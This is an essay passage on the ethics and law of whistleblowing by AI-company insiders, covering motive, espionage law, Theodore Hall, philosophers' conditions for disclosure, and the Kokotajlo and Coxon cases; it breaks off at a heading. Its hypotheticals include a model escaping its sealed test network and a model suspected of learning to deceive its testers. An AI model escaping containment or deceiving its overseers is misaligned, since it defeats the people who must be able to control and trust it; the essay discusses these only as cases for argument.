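Motive is the reason someone acts, while intent is what they mean their act to do or know it will do. An engineer who sells model weights to a foreign ministry to pay for his daughter's surgery has a sympathetic motive, but he still intends the ministry to have the weights. A tester can report a hidden safety failure out of hatred for her manager and still intend only to inform a regulator.

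Most whistleblower laws would protect the tester, and espionage law would punish the engineer. Motive can help to prove intent, but it is only evidence. An engineer who admires a foreign government, for example, is more likely than others to have meant to help it. The judge acquitted Linwei Ding of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved what he intended when he copied Google's files, not because his reasons were good.

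### How whistleblower law moved away from motive

Until 2013, British workers were protected only if they made the disclosure in good faith, which the statute did not define. The explanatory notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013) cite a 2004 case, *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre*, under which a disclosure was unlikely to count if the worker's predominant motive was an ulterior purpose rather than righting a wrong. So a worker with accurate information and good grounds for believing it could lose the whole claim if a tribunal decided that he had acted mainly out of anger.

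The 2013 Act removed good faith from the test for protection. A tribunal can now consider it only when setting compensation, which it may cut by up to 25% if the worker did not act in good faith. The same Act added the requirement that workers reasonably believe their disclosure to be in the public interest. This requirement concerns their belief about the information, so a worker motivated by spite can still meet it.

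The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, goes further. Under recital 32, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the binding articles, motives "should be irrelevant" to protection. The directive relies on its reasonable-grounds test to keep out malicious reports, which someone who knowingly reports a falsehood cannot pass. Insiders depend economically on the people they report, whatever their motives, and the preamble gives this dependence as the reason they need protection.

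Two exceptions in the directive's preamble don't depend on motive, though they appear to. The directive doesn't cover informants who are registered with an authority and report for a reward, because separate procedures protect their anonymity. Countries may also send purely personal disputes between colleagues to other procedures. If an employee reports that a colleague he dislikes deleted a failed safety test, the dispute isn't purely personal, because the missing test affects everyone who uses the model.

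American whistleblower protection also usually depends on reasonable belief, so an employee who wants revenge can still qualify under California's section 1102.5, SB 53 or the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

Congress has even given people a financial motive to report wrongdoing. Under the SEC's award programme, which dates from 2010, someone who voluntarily gives the agency original information about a breach of securities law can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. Such a programme makes sense only if information can be valuable even when the person providing it wants to be paid.

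The American trade-secret immunity covers disclosures made "solely" for the purpose of reporting a violation, which seems to make motive matter. A company could argue that an engineer hoping for an SEC award had a second purpose. A court could accept that argument, but the better reading is that "purpose" means what the disclosure is for, not what the engineer hopes to gain by it. If he gives the file to the SEC and does nothing else with it, he has disclosed it solely to report a violation, whether he wants justice, money or revenge. Otherwise, Congress would have created an immunity in 2016 that excluded anyone who wanted the awards it created in 2010.

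The European Court of Human Rights still treats motive as a criterion, and in *Halet* it repeated that motive is a "determinant factor". It checks for a desire for personal advantage, a grudge against the employer or any other ulterior motive. Judges can't observe these directly, so they look at conduct. The employee's case is stronger if the disclosure contains no gratuitous personal attack, if he first tried to fix the problem inside the company, and if he did not rush to the media or hand out flyers to get maximum attention. Good faith also depends partly on the basis for the employee's belief, and the Court has refused to find it in someone who relied on a mere rumour.

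Raphaël Halet passed this test easily. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Victory for whistleblowers* recounts that the Court noted he had not acted for profit or to harm his employer. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a vengeful employee with the same 16 tax documents would be protected. This matters for an insider with a grudge if the danger she reports breaches no EU law, because the directive then does not protect her and she may have to rely on the Court's criteria, under which her motive would count against her.

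Espionage law also disregards motive, but here the rule works against well-meaning defendants. The U.S. Code's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government* makes it a crime to pass defence information to a foreign government "with intent or reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to the advantage of a foreign nation. Because advantage to a foreign nation is enough, someone who loves the United States can break this law by helping an ally. Good motives are no defence to economic espionage either.

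### Does the public get the same information either way?

The case for ignoring motive starts with the public's need to know. If a company hid a test in which its model explained how to make a nerve agent, that need is the same whether an employee reported it out of conscience or resentment. A motive test would also give the company a reason to investigate the employee instead of the model. And it would rule out far too many whistleblowers, since an employee whose managers have dismissed her warnings for a year will usually have a grievance.

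The insider's motive often affects what the public learns, because the insider chooses what to hand over. Imagine a safety team that runs 20 tests on a model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even a safe model would fail one on average. An employee who wants the truth known hands over all 20 results, while one who wants his manager sacked might hand over only the failure. That result would be genuine, but it would mislead anyone who read it without the others. He could also exaggerate in his covering letter, or leave out the email in which the manager ordered a repeat of the test.

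This is a good reason for recipients to ask about motive, but not a good reason to deny someone protection. A recipient who knows about the grudge can ask for the other 19 results. A regulator can often order the company to produce them, but a journalist can only request them, and the story may have run by the time the full set comes out. Motive therefore matters more when an insider goes to the press. British law is about right on this, because a worker acting for personal gain can still get protection for a report to a regulator but not for one to a newspaper.

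### Resentment, rewards and a rival's money

The table shows how the rules would probably treat three people who each report a real safety failure, have reasonable grounds and meet the other legal conditions. One resents his manager, one wants a reward, and one has secretly taken a competitor's money to make the report.

| Rule | Resentful employee | Reward seeker | Paid by a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
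| EU directive | Protected | Protected, unless registered with an authority as a paid informant | Protected for the report itself |
| British law, report to the employer or a regulator | Protected, but may lose up to 25% of compensation | The same | The same |
| British law, report to a newspaper | Protected if going to the newspaper was reasonable | Not protected if the newspaper pays | Not protected |
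| European Court of Human Rights | The grudge counts against him | The personal advantage counts against her | The personal advantage counts heavily against him |
| California's section 1102.5, report to an agency | Protected | Protected | Protected for the report, but the company could dismiss him for taking the money |

The resentful employee is the easy case, because a grudge does not stop a disclosure from being whistleblowing. It may explain why he spoke up when more contented colleagues kept quiet. If he gave the regulator only the most damaging of 300 pages, the regulator can ask for the rest, and firing him would not help it get them.

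The SEC pays a reward seeker only after a successful case, so invented evidence should earn her nothing. But she has a reason to look for securities fraud and ignore a danger that the company described honestly to investors, because reporting that danger wouldn't earn her an award. She may also wait while the fraud grows, because larger penalties mean a larger award. The SEC can discourage waiting by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, but that gives her no reason to report the danger.

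Payment by a competitor is a harder case. If a rival company pays an engineer $200,000 to tell a regulator about a skipped safety test, and he tells the truth, the public gains as much as it would from an unpaid report. But the rival has chosen which danger comes to light, and it is unlikely to pay anyone to report its own. It also now has a paid contact inside another developer, and he may find it hard to refuse if the rival next asks for training code.

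It makes sense to judge each of his disclosures separately. His report to the regulator deserves protection, but he should have to say who paid him so that the regulator knows to look for what he left out. Nothing he gives the rival deserves protection. Sending it a copy of the test log may help it time its next release, but doesn't warn anyone who could order the test.

### Theodore Hall and the American monopoly

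Theodore Hall had a much grander motive than these three. He was the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In late 1944, aged 19, he contacted Soviet officials during a short holiday in New York and gave them a bundle of documents. The Independent's *Obituary* reports that other bundles followed over the next few months and were especially valuable for what they revealed about the plutonium bomb, the type later dropped on Nagasaki.

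By 1950 American code-breakers had decoded a Soviet cable that named Theodore Hall. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, since using the cable in court would have revealed that the Americans could read Soviet messages. An FBI agent quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999) was convinced of Hall's guilt but could never find enough other evidence. So no court tested Hall's account of why he did it.

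Hall said in a statement that he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war (Los Angeles Times, *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*). According to The Independent, he feared that a depression might bring a fascist government to power in the United States. He also thought it wrong to exclude the Soviet Union, an ally that was doing most of the fighting against Hitler. Gusterson (2023) adds that Hall was worried by reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had called the Soviet Union the bomb's "real" target.

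Hall may well have been sincere. He volunteered, and his fears fit the politics of a left-wing student who had grown up in the Depression. But The Independent warns that the details rest on his own word, given half a century later. He claimed that he had planned only "a very limited contact" to tell the Soviets that the project existed, which is the hardest part to accept because he kept delivering documents for months. According to the Nuclear Museum, he went on passing information about the hydrogen bomb after the war. Perhaps he did plan one brief meeting and then found it hard to stop.

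His intent is much clearer than his motive, because he meant the Soviet government to have the design. By his own account, he hoped to end the monopoly by giving a second country the bomb. In 1944, espionage law already covered helping a foreign nation, so a jury could have believed everything he said about his motives and still convicted him.

### Can secretly helping a state be whistleblowing?

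On a generous reading, Hall meets the definition of a whistleblower. He saw a danger and told someone who could act on it. He also had few alternatives, because wartime secrecy ruled out going to the press, and the officials he might have complained to were running the project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, later used approved channels, privately advising the government to pursue arms control and avoid developing the hydrogen bomb. He lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing that Gusterson calls "clearly rigged".

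Hall's defenders can also argue that he might have saved lives. A Russian who had helped design the first Soviet bomb told Gusterson that after the test he felt he could sleep again. Dave Lindorff suggests in the subtitle of his biography of Hall, *Spy for No Country*, that Hall "may have saved the world".

Hall's critics object first to the recipient, Stalin's Soviet Union. The Bulwark's *A Misleading New Portrait of an Atomic Spy* points out that Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea once he had an atomic bomb, a copy of the Los Alamos design. It also argues that if Hall had got his way, only Stalin would have had the bomb. This second argument is at most a criticism of Hall's wishes, because giving the Soviets the design did not deprive the United States of it. Hall later admitted that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state, though he was "by no means ashamed"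 of his younger self.

Hall's defenders and critics both overstate the consequences of his spying. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists credits to espionage. But Gusterson estimates that the time saved was only about two years, and Klaus Fuchs, another spy at Los Alamos, was independently passing on similar information. Hall deserves credit or blame only for what those two years changed. The invasion of South Korea in June 1950 falls within that period, which gives the critics some support, but the timing does not prove that Stalin approved the invasion because he had the bomb.

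The contents of the bundles are better evidence against Hall than anything that happened afterwards. If he had told the Soviets only that the project existed, he could fairly have called it a warning. A bomb design is much more than a warning, because nobody needs it to understand the danger and its main use is to build another bomb. Hall also chose the remedy himself, which was to have two nuclear powers deter each other, and acted on it without consulting anyone who might object.

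Other scientists wanted international control of nuclear weapons instead. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists praised the "non-arrogating" scientists, apparently those who did not take such decisions upon themselves, for working for peace and against proliferation. It conceded that they had failed to stop the hydrogen bomb or the endless multiplication of nuclear weapons. So their approach also had a poor record, but it left the decision with more than one person.

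Sincere people are often wrong, and it takes only one of them to make a secret transfer. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a one in 500 chance of wrongly concluding that only a secret transfer can prevent a disaster (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one will do so is about 86%. Employees will send mistaken reports to regulators for the same reason, but a regulator can investigate a mistaken report and drop it, while a bomb design can't be taken back once it has been shared.

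Hall's transfer was therefore not whistleblowing, even if he told the whole truth about his motives. His sincerity and his age are reasons to judge him less harshly than someone who did it for money. An AI engineer who feared that one government would monopolise a dangerous technology could make Hall's argument almost word for word. But if she gave another state the model weights, its engineers might have the model running within days, whereas the Soviet Union needed nearly five years to turn Hall's first documents into a bomb. She would also have less excuse than Hall did, because she could take her fears to a regulator, Congress or, at some legal risk, a newspaper.

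## When is it right to go outside the company?

Whistleblower laws determine when an employer may punish an insider for speaking out. Whether the insider ought to speak out is a separate question. Philosophers have mostly tried to answer it with cases involving cars, rockets and spy agencies in mind. A hypothetical case at an AI company makes their answers easier to compare.

An engineer at a frontier developer looks after the sealed network in which the company tests new models. One night in March a model escapes and runs for nine hours on an internet-connected server before anyone notices. It does no damage. The law requires the company to report such containment failures to a regulator, but its next report, which relies on the engineer's logs, leaves this one out. She complains to her manager, then to the head of safety, then to the board of directors. Three months later nobody has corrected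 the report or repaired the fault. She has six pages of logs that show the escape. Experts disagree about whether such an escape could ever end in disaster.

### Loyalty, promises and the last resort

The business ethicist Richard De George drew up what The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes as the standard framework for deciding such cases. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it as a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about the safety of a product if:

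1. the harm that the product will do is serious and considerable;
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors;
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

The engineer has made all the complaints De George requires, but she may not be able to point to serious harm, because the escape hurt nobody. The model isn't on sale either, but that matters less because the Ethics Centre's fuller wording covers harm from a company's "product or policy" to anyone, including bystanders. A careless way of testing an unreleased model could therefore count.

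The philosopher Sissela Bok explained why an employee should normally complain inside the company first. Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation. A whistleblower is dissenting, so she has to get her facts right. She is also breaching loyalty to her colleagues, so she should first look for a less damaging route. And because she accuses particular people, she has to be fair to them.

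Bok treated whistleblowing as a last alternative, but she allowed an employee to skip the regular channels if they don't apply to the problem, if there is no time to use them, or if the institution is so corrupt or coercive that it would silence the employee. *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, by Kumar and Santoro, quotes this passage.

De George's wording has no such exceptions. Taken literally, it would require the engineer to go to the board even if the board had ordered the omission. TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, gives its engineering students a more sensible version, in which the whistleblower uses as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. The engineer has waited three months without the fault being fixed, which is enough under any of these versions.

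The company could still object that the engineer signed a confidentiality agreement and should keep her word. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, answered the same objection for officials who disclose state secrets by arguing that a promise's moral weight depends partly on what was promised. A gangster in *The Sopranos* who promises his boss to kill a rival has no duty to do it. By the same reasoning, the engineer's agreement gives her a good reason to keep the training code secret but a very poor reason to help mislead a regulator.

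### When does she have a duty to speak?

De George set a higher bar for saying that an engineer *must* speak. Beyond the conditions for permission, he required documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company's policy is wrong, and strong evidence that making the information public "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

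The engineer would probably have no duty under this rule. Her logs could convince an impartial observer that the model escaped. But she can't show that speaking out will prevent a disaster, because there probably wouldn't be one even if she stayed silent.

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory is inconsistent with what we know about real whistleblowers. He pointed to three problems:

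- **Burden.** The theory treats a whistleblower like a passer-by who ought to rescue a stranger if it costs him little. Real whistleblowers often lose their careers, so the theory would excuse almost all of them from any duty.
- **Missing harm.** Whistleblowers often reveal conduct that is wrong although it injures nobody in the ordinary sense, such as lying to an inquiry.
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so prevention is a strange thing to base their duty on.

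Davis tested his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against the launch in January 1986, but his managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven astronauts. Boisjoly then testified to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Most people think he was right to testify, even though it was too late to save the crew.

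In Davis's theory the duty comes from complicity, meaning a person's own part in a wrong that the organisation commits. An employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suitable who acts for it, if:

- she learned it through her work for an organisation that she joined voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she keeps quiet;
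- both beliefs are justified and also true.

This closely fits the engineer's case. The company used her logs to write a misleading report, so her work is already part of the deception. Resigning would not end her involvement, because the regulator would still be relying on the report. She doesn't have to predict a catastrophe, since deceiving a safety regulator is seriously wrong even if nothing goes wrong with the model.

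Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and cases such as Challenger. They have a point about whistleblowing that fails, because a rule can require good evidence that speaking out will help without implying that the whistleblower was wrong to speak out if it doesn't. Similarly, a doctor can be right to try a treatment that fails.

Davis's theory also makes the duty depend heavily on what work a person does. Suppose an accountant at the same company finds the logs on a shared drive and learns about the omission. He didn't work on the report, so he is not complicit in it and has no duty under Davis's conditions. Yet he knows what the engineer knows, and the public is in just as much danger. Complicity gives the engineer an extra reason to speak, but people who aren't complicit must sometimes have a reason too.

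The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue that the duty comes with the job. An institution gives its members powers for particular purposes, and they owe one another an account of how they use those powers. When someone abuses them, the others have a duty to help the institution notice and correct the abuse. On this view, whistleblowing should be an ordinary part of working life, with safe channels that make heroism unnecessary. The engineer's duty began when she saw the omission, and any colleague who saw it had the same duty.

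Ceva and Bocchiola wrote mainly about public institutions, but an engineer who guards a containment system has something like a public office. The law depends on her company to report failures honestly, and the company depends on her to record them. Their theory is better at explaining why the engineer had to complain to her manager than what she should do after the board ignored her.

Kumar and Santoro also think whistleblowing can be a duty. They say morality demands it when only the potential whistleblower has the information. Taken literally, that condition would exempt the engineer, because her managers have the information too. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone else who has the information will act on it, and after three months it seems that nobody will.

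The engineer ought to tell the regulator because her own work helped to mislead it, recording these failures is her job, and nobody else is likely to speak up. Doing so may harm her seriously, but less so if the law protects the report, as California's section 1102.5 would.

### Does accepting a risk show good intent?

Kumar and Santoro argue that justified whistleblowing must communicate honestly, serve the public interest, and come from the right kind of intent. Because motives are hard to observe, they propose a "harm test" for intent. The whistleblower passes if she expects to risk more harm to herself than she stands to gain.

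Oddly, a stronger law against retaliation can make the engineer fail the test. Suppose she thinks she has a 30% chance of losing a job worth $400,000 to her, an expected loss of $120,000. She also has a 5% chance of a $1 million reward, an expected gain of $50,000. She passes because her expected loss exceeds her expected gain. If the legislature then strengthens the law and her chance of losing the job falls to 10%, her expected loss falls to $40,000 and she fails, although the escape and the logs are the same as before.

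People should not do worse on a moral test because the law has started to protect them. Kumar and Santoro admit that the test can't justify a disclosure by itself. It works better as evidence of motive, since a person who accepts a large risk for no reward is unlikely to be acting out of self-interest. But a person who accepts a small risk may be equally sincere.

### Who gave her the right to decide?

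Writers on state secrets have pressed a different objection, which is that nobody appointed the whistleblower to decide what the public should know.

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, accepts that governments use secrecy to hide abuses. According to a 2013 New Statesman review of his book, he thinks judges and lawmakers are too deferential to the executive to oversee it, so the public has to rely on individuals. But according to Kumar and Santoro, he objects that these individuals have no authority from citizens, damage the trust and loyalty a government needs to function, and rarely know enough about the context to foresee a disclosure's effects.

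Sagar would still allow some disclosures. Lawfare quotes his five conditions: the disclosure reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety, is as limited in scope and scale as possible, and "is made publicly". He means that officials should give their names so the public can judge their motives, but he relaxes this last condition for disclosures of gross wrongdoing.

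Delmas calls the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets "political vigilantism". Unlike ordinary vigilantes, who take over the work of the police, political vigilantes break through the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. Delmas thinks this is wrong on its face in a democracy, because citizens decided together who should hold that power. But she distinguishes political vigilantes from traitors, who try to weaken the institutions that protect the state.

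She thinks a disclosure can be justified if it meets three conditions. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The whistleblower should generally try lawful means first, unless they would be useless. The whistleblower must also take serious precautions against harm, including choosing recipients carefully and editing the material.

Delmas uses the exception for useless channels to defend Edward Snowden, who did not try to go up the chain of command. Snowden had good reason to expect no better treatment than Thomas Drake, an earlier whistleblower at the same agency. Drake had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and congressional committees. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges before trial.

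Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, agrees with Sagar and Delmas that disclosing classified documents is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. A whistleblower who publishes a secret undoes elected officials' decision to keep it, whereas a protester only asks them to change a decision. But Boot wants courts to accept a defence for people who disclose in the public interest, as a last resort, and while minimising harm. He defines the public interest as interests that people share as members of the public. Someone who meets the public interest condition but skips the other channels, or is careless about harm, would probably get a lighter sentence, while someone who fails it would have no defence.

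In *The Public Interest Defense*, Thoelecke (2026) proposes a narrow defence of this kind for the American Espionage Act, which currently has none. In *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, Eslami (2023) disputes Boot's starting point. Eslami argues that one could just as easily call whistleblowing right unless something outweighs it, and that both claims would be mistaken.

Whoever is right about governments, the objection changes when the secret belongs to a company. The legislature had decided that the regulator should know about containment failures, and the engineer's managers, whom nobody elected, overrode that decision when they left one out. The charge of vigilantism therefore fits the managers better than the engineer, who restores the legislature's decision by sending the logs to the regulator.

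The objection is somewhat stronger if she goes to a newspaper. A legislature may want a regulator to know about an incident while keeping the details from the public, as California does with reports from covered employees under SB 53. An engineer who publishes such details overrides that choice on her own authority.

How much Sagar's worry about context matters also depends on who receives the disclosure. Perhaps the company told the regulator about the escape by telephone, and they agreed to keep it out of the written report until someone had closed a security hole. The engineer might not know this. If she writes to the regulator in confidence, an official can explain the agreement and little harm results. If she goes to a newspaper, it may accuse innocent people of a cover-up and alert attackers to the hole.

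Kumar and Santoro argue against Sagar that every choice involves uncertainty, so a rule that requires knowing all the consequences would forbid every disclosure. They are right that his standard is too demanding. But an insider who doesn't know the context should prefer to disclose to someone who does.

They also defend anonymity. If retaliation is likely and the only alternative is silence, they prefer an anonymous disclosure with proper evidence. They cite the ethicist Frederick Elliston, who argued that people can check evidence without knowing who supplied it. The regulator can check the engineer's logs this way, by comparing them with the company's servers. But if she had only her memory of a private meeting, the regulator would need to know whether she was in the room and whether she had a reason to lie.

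### How different facts would change the answer

All these accounts would permit the engineer to tell the regulator, provided the escape is serious enough. This assumes that the accounts written about governments are adapted to companies. The accounts give different answers when the facts of the case change.

| Change to the case | Accounts that give a different answer | Accounts that give the same answer |
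|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees that the escape could never have hurt anyone | De George withdraws permission, because there is no serious harm | Davis still sees a duty if misleading the regulator was seriously wrong |
| The regulator is known for ignoring reports | De George drops any duty, because speaking would prevent nothing | Davis does not require success |
| An accountant whose work played no part in the report finds the logs | Davis sees no duty | De George asks the same questions of any worker |
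| She skips the board because it ordered the omission | De George withdraws permission, on a literal reading | Bok and Delmas excuse her from channels that would silence her or achieve nothing |
| She wants to stay anonymous | Sagar objects, unless the wrongdoing is gross | Kumar and Santoro accept it if she lacks protection |

De George's answer changes most often, mainly because it depends so heavily on the harm and on whether speaking out will prevent it. This is a serious weakness in a field where people disagree about what the harm would be.

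### A catastrophe that may never happen

De George's conditions suit a case like a car with a dangerous fuel tank. Engineers can crash a few cars, see which catch fire and estimate how many drivers will be burned. Nobody can do this for the worst outcomes feared from AI, such as a model that permanently escapes its developer's control and copies itself across the internet. Such an outcome may be very unlikely but could kill enormous numbers of people, and experts who have studied it for years disagree about whether it could happen at all.

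A reasonable, impartial observer hearing these experts might well refuse to take a side. The engineer could then never meet De George's standard of evidence, however good her logs were. Bok's account has the same difficulty, because she wanted a threat to be present or imminent and concrete enough to attribute to particular people, and she thought risks far in the future were too remote. Sagar's chapter *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?* requires an "immediate and serious threat". Insiders who followed these rules strictly would keep quiet about the largest dangers until it was too late to warn anyone.

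One way to repair the rule is to multiply the size of the harm by its probability. Suppose the engineer thinks an unrepaired fault has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ten million deaths. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths, which is serious. But a sceptical colleague puts the chance at one in 100 million, which makes the expected toll a tenth of one death. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, and neither has data that could show who is right.

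This fix would also let any alarmed employee justify a disclosure, because almost any probability above zero will seem high enough if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. Managers could use the same arithmetic to justify silence by imagining a small chance that the disclosure would help a terrorist kill millions.

A better standard is to require strong evidence of what happened and accept weaker evidence of what it might lead to. Under Kumar and Santoro's rules for honest communication, a whistleblower should be as informative as possible for her audience, disclose nothing she knows to be false, and disclose nothing without adequate evidence. The engineer has adequate evidence that the model was outside its network for nine hours and that the report omits the escape. She doesn't have adequate evidence that the next escape will kill anyone, so she shouldn't say it will.

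The insider doesn't need to show that disaster is likely. By requiring companies to report containment failures, lawmakers have already judged that such failures deserve attention even when disaster is unlikely. She can leave it to the regulator to estimate the danger, which the managers prevented it from doing.

Many AI dangers fall under no reporting rule, so the conditions need a version that works without one. An insider could be justified in giving confidential information to a regulator if:

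- she can document a specific event, test result or decision, and keeps what she saw apart from what she infers;
- published work by independent experts treats that kind of event as a possible route to grave harm, even if they disagree about how likely it is;
- the people responsible for judging the danger don't have the information, or have a false version of it;
- she has tried to resolve the problem inside the company, as far as the urgency and her own safety allow;
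- she has good reason to think that the recipient will look into it.

The last condition replaces De George's demand for strong evidence that disclosure will prevent the harm. Nobody can prove that an inspection prevented an unlikely disaster, but an insider can often tell whether a regulator has the power and staff to inspect. A danger to millions is worth investigating at a much lower probability than a danger to one person, but the insider still needs equally strong evidence about the event itself.

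Going to a newspaper should meet a stricter standard than going to a regulator, because a false alarm in print can ruin the people it names. The engineer should go to the press only if the regulator has had a fair chance to act and hasn't, or if the harm is likely to happen before the regulator can act. Article 15 of the EU directive sets a similar rule.

A deluded employee can complain through every channel, black out every name and still publish something that should have stayed secret. Delmas is therefore too optimistic in thinking that deluded whistleblowers pose almost no risk if they try lawful means first and take precautions. The requirement that someone responsible lack the facts restrains such an employee more, as the cases of three of the engineer's colleagues show.

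Suppose an employee has read widely about AI and believes that any model larger than the current one may kill everybody. The company has told the regulator everything it knows, and he has found no event or test result that it has hidden. He may be right about the danger, but he has only an argument, and he can resign and make it in public without taking any documents.

Another employee finds a memo in which managers put the chance of losing control of the next model at 2%, although they have told the regulator that the risk is negligible. She should send the regulator the memo. The 2% may be a poor guess, but she doesn't have to defend it, because the memo shows that the company told the regulator something it didn't believe.

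The third insider is the hardest to refuse. He has seen a model give some strange answers in a test and thinks it is learning to deceive its testers. His managers investigated, concluded that the answers were noise, and sent the regulator the full results along with his objections. The regulator agreed with the managers. Under the adapted conditions, he has no good case for giving the test records to a newspaper. If he is right, those conditions will have kept strong evidence for a true warning from the public. But when he wants to publish, nobody can tell whether he is right or is one of the colleagues who are just as certain and wrong.

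## Can an insider warn the public without helping rivals?

An insider who warns the public in general terms gives rivals almost no useful information, but the public has to take her word for it. If she publishes documents, people can check what she says, but competitors and foreign governments can read them too. Two of the best-known people to leave AI developers over safety, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, gave their warnings without publishing technical secrets.

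### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or mention that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that he has said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

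The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024 and then published some of OpenAI's exit documents. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, he hadn't known about the clause, and OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Whistleblowers later complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged reports to regulators, which Rule 21F-17 forbids.

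Anyone could check the complaint about the exit terms, because it concerned a written contract, and no rival could learn how to build a better model from it. The contract proved that OpenAI had tried to prevent criticism, but it couldn't show whether Kokotajlo was right to distrust the company with more powerful systems.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed the open letter of June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

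1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with all of these and with the public, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".
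4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third principle would cover a speech or an interview, and the fourth would cover documents. Only the third mentions trade secrets. The fourth has a looser condition, that people avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily".

Saunders, one of the letter's signatories, defines trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to replicate it. Confidential information is anything non-public, so it includes trade secrets as well as internal discussions and safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. If the letter uses the terms this way, its fourth principle would allow an insider to publish even a trade secret,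 provided that the warning needed it and everything else had failed.

The fourth principle also lets people go straight to the public as long as no adequate anonymous process exists, and none did in 2024. California now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and the European AI Office has its own reporting tool, but neither is the independent expert organisation that the signatories wanted. An insider could therefore argue that the exception still applies, but that reading would be too generous if a competent regulator was ready to read the documents in confidence.

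### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, worked for about three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that his post had over 115 million views within about a day, and that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

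Coxon's most informative claim was that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outsiders could not easily know that, and his colleagues could confirm it without giving away any secrets. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up.

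Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Coxon probably had some influence, but The Irish Times reports that researchers at several companies had been discussing what to do since the Hugging Face break-in in July, so he may only have sped up a change that had already begun.

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes him as saying that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also testified. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, called them whistleblowers, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). She has proposed a law that would give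 whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). Coxon could not have earned anything under that law for his resignation post, because he didn't report a violation.

### Why critics find such warnings hard to check

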